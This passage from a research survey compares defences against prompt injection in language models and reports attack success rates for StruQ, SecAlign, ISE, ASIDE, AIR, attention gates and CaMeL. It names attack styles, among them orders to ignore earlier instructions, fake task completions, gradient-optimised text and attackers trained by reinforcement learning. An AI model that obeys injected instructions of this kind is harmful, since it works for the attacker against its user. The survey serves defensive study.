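*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues) puts the prompt and the data in separate parts of a structured query, with special tokens marking each part. It fine-tunes the model on examples that include instructions in the data, which the correct answer ignores. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to the same attacked prompt and trains the model to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows the injection. In both methods, the source signal is only a marker at the edge of each part, and the model has to learn from the examples how to use it.

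This works very well on fixed attacks. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) reports that injections into ordinary writing tasks succeeded 51.4% of the time on Llama 3 8B, and 94.7% of the time when the attacker optimised the text using the model's gradients. StruQ reduced these rates to 0% and 2.9%, and SecAlign to 0% and 1.9%, without making ordinary answers worse. Both did less well on a separate security benchmark, where StruQ reduced attack success from 49.1% to 10.9% and SecAlign reduced it to 18.2%.

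An attacker that learns from its failures succeeds much more often than fixed attacks do. Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections. The best version of this attacker succeeded in 82% of attempts against Llama 3.3 70B defended with a later version of SecAlign, compared with 99% against the undefended model. Fixed attacks on the same benchmark had succeeded 5% of the time against SecAlign.

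### Learning what attacks look like

A model trained on examples can also learn a shortcut that fits them, such as the position of an instruction, a concern raised in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a test, in which the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B with StruQ-style markers, once on clean examples and once on examples that included attacks. The usual test attacks come at the end of the data, but the researchers also built versions with attack text at both the beginning and the end. The table shows attack success rates.

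| Type of attack | Trained on clean examples, text at both ends | Trained on attacks, text at the end | Trained on attacks, text at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 33.7% | 1.0% | 32.2% |
| Line breaks, then the instruction | 28.4% | 0.5% | 23.6% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 48.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Fake answer to the user's task, then the instruction | 87.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

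For a plain instruction, the new placement removed nearly all the benefit of training on attacks, but most of the benefit remained for the two types that look most like attacks. This is consistent with the model having learned partly where injections usually appear and partly how they are usually worded, rather than a general rule about data. But the new versions also add text, so position may not explain the whole change.

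Shortcuts can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Shilov and colleagues tested the SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B on school maths problems with no untrusted text. It solved 92.2% of them when the prompt contained only the problem, but 2.0% when the prompt also included one worked example. The original model solved more than 90% in both cases. They suggest that fine-tuning on a narrow set of single-turn prompts taught the model correlations specific to that format. The model may have learned to treat an extra question as an injection, even when the user had supplied it.

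### A label on every token

Markers at the edge of a long email may be thousands of tokens away from the hidden line. Wu and colleagues' method, Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), labels every token instead. A model normally begins by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. ISE adds a second learned vector for the token's role:

*e*′ = *e*(token) + *r*(role),

where the role is system, user, data or output. The word "forward" therefore starts with a different vector in the email than in the user's request.

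With clean training examples, the four attack types succeeded on Llama 2 13B an average of 49% of the time with markers alone and 34% with ISE. With attacks in the training data and attack text at both ends, ISE lowered the average from 17% to 10%. The quality of ordinary answers changed by less than two percentage points.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) retrained ISE on the same Llama model without attacks in the training data and found almost no benefit. Attack success on a similar test was 44.2% with ISE and 45.3% without it. Their comparison model had markers and a prompt explaining which part was data, so ISE may have had less to add. ISE also did not consistently improve separation across their six models.

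### Rotating the data

ASIDE changes the embeddings of data tokens by rotating them instead of adding a vector. It splits the entries of each embedding into pairs and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*).

The dot product of the old and new pairs is −*ab* + *ab* = 0. A word's vector in the data is therefore at right angles to its vector in an instruction and has the same length. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters. The model only has to learn to read the rotated vectors, and the researchers trained it to do this on about 52,000 ordinary examples containing no attacks.

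The table shows average attack success across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

| Indirect injection test | Markers and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in text (BIPIA) | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| Attacks in code (BIPIA) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ's standard attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| New variants of those attacks | 45% | 36% |

Separation scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points, and ordinary ability stayed about the same, though Mistral's fell on one of two measures. These gains are smaller than those from SecAlign but better evidence about the source signal, because the training included no attacks for the models to memorise. Penman calculated that ASIDE closes 48% of the gap between its baseline and perfect separation, compared with 96% for his overlay, which was trained on planted instructions.

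The ASIDE paper tested only single exchanges. When Shilov and colleagues trained an ASIDE version of gpt-oss-20b and gave it AgentDojo's tools, it completed only 10% of the user's tasks because it rarely produced usable tool calls. An agent that fails at most of its tasks is of little use, even if attacks on it rarely succeed.

### Repeating the signal at every layer

ISE and ASIDE mark a token once, at the input. In an earlier paper than the one on failures of the hierarchy, Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, proposed that such a signal weakens on its way through the model. Their method, AIR, adds it again at each layer. If *x*ᵢⱼ is the state of token *i* entering layer *j*, and *k*ᵢ is the token's privilege level, then

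*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ + *S*ⱼ[*k*ᵢ],

where *S*ⱼ holds one learned vector per level for that layer. With three levels, this adds about 400,000 parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model.

The researchers trained three base models to follow instructions, then trained them to resist injections using either correct answers, as in StruQ, or preferred and rejected answers, as in SecAlign. Markers, ISE and AIR all kept the success rate of handwritten attacks at or below 1%. Their results differed when the attacker used the model's gradients to optimise 100 tokens of text.

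| Model and training | Markers | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, correct answers | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, preferences | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, preferences | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, preferences | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Without any defence, the same attack succeeded 77.5% of the time on the smallest model and 99.5% on the other two. The attacker had 200 optimisation steps against the preference-trained models and 50 against the others, so the advantage of preference training is larger than the table shows. AIR mostly preserved the quality of ordinary answers, though it fell by 4.2% in one case.

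AIR had the lowest rate in every row, which supports the idea that a repeated signal helps. But every attack tried to make the model print the word "hacked!" in a single exchange. An agent choosing between tools could behave differently.

### Reading the hidden line without dropping it

If the user asks for a translation of the supplier's email, the agent should translate the hidden line too. The SEP score doesn't distinguish between a model that handles such a line as data and one that leaves it out, because the witness is missing in both cases. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a test that separates the two. In one example, the model has to list the universities in a text that contains an inserted question about which state Stanford is in. If the output contains "California", the model answered the question. If the list includes Stanford, the model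 processed the question as data, and if Stanford is missing, the model ignored the question.

Without a defence, Llama 3.3 70B answered the inserted questions in 52.2% of cases and ignored them in 3.5%. With SecAlign, it answered them in 0.7% and ignored them in 29.0%, so part of SecAlign's protection comes from dropping text that the user needed. None of the 48 configurations did well at avoiding both errors. However, Hermon and colleagues found that some defences get the model to process inserted text as the user asked when it would otherwise have obeyed it, while others mainly suppress the text.

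The training target can encourage this suppression. In *SecOPD* (2026), the model answers a prompt containing an injection, and the original version of the model scores each word of that answer after reading the same prompt without the injection. This gives detailed feedback and teaches the model to answer as if the injection were absent. In a translation task, though, the scoring model would not see the injected line, so it would probably penalise a correct translation of it.

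By contrast, DRIP, a 2025 design, aims to remove the command while keeping the information. It edits the representation of each data token and gives the trusted instruction its own residual path. On the competition account, the edit should weaken the injected task's state and the extra path strengthen the trusted task's state, so DRIP is the design closest to the corollary.

Shilov and colleagues' attention gates put the source signal in the attention heads. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gates have 46,080 trainable parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign. Both defences used the same training recipe, so comparing them helps show how the form of the defence affects the results. The strongest trained attacker succeeded in 1% of attempts against the gates and 82% against SecAlign. With one worked example in the prompt, the gated model solved 93.2% of the maths problems.

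Those attack rates aren't upper limits. On gpt-oss-20b, an attacker trained against SecAlign succeeded more often against the gates (10%) than one trained against the gates themselves (3%), probably because the second attacker succeeded too rarely to learn much. An attacker with access to the weights could still break the gates in half of the test cases, using about three times as much computation as breaking the undefended model required.

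*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) reports an even lower attack success rate for a transformer that tracks where text came from. The rate was zero on three datasets outside its training distribution, compared with 17% to 24% for the undefended Llama 3 8B. But the attacks in these datasets were fixed, and SecAlign also looked close to perfect on fixed attacks.

### Changed behaviour and changed representations

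The published results for StruQ, SecAlign and AIR describe model outputs. They don't show whether an injected instruction stops forming a task state, forms a weaker one, or is overridden at a later stage. Wan and colleagues' tuning of conflict-sensitive layers doesn't answer this question either.

ASIDE reports more direct evidence from linear probes trained at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. In the standard model, the probes became reliable only after several layers. With ISE, their accuracy was perfect at the input but later fell to about the standard level, as Kariyappa and Suh's explanation would predict. With ASIDE, it was perfect at the input, as expected since the rotation puts the information there, and remained the highest throughout. The result for the standard model matters more for premise 4. Its later layers did contain information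 about source, so its weakness may lie partly in how it uses that information.

The researchers also found a direction in the activations that represents "this is an instruction". It was active on 39% of the tokens in instructions planted in the data in the standard model, and on 15% in the ASIDE model. When they gave the planted instructions ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, without changing the text, the ASIDE model carried them out almost twice as often, so the rotation causes some of the protection.

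This is good evidence that changing the source signal changes behaviour, but the intervention doesn't show that the change happens through the "instruction" direction. That direction also marks instructions in general, so it isn't a task representation in the sense of premise 1. To connect ASIDE to task competition, a researcher would have to measure the "forward" and "summarise" states with both kinds of embedding, then restore the "forward" state while leaving the rotation in place. If the breach returned, the rotation would have been protecting the agent by weakening the injected task.

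*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) uses a theorem to argue that attackers will keep bypassing software defences as long as instructions and data share one embedding space. It compares the problem to buffer overflows, in which a program mistakes stored data for code. After processors gained a way to mark memory as non-executable, attackers found ways around it, and security came to depend on several layers of protection.

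CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, instead limits what an agent can do, regardless of what the model represents internally. It separates data flow from control flow (*CARI*, 2026) and uses two models with capability-based security (*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, 2026). Developers who rely on this approach accept that the model may still mistake data for instructions, and that safety depends on restricting the actions that could follow.
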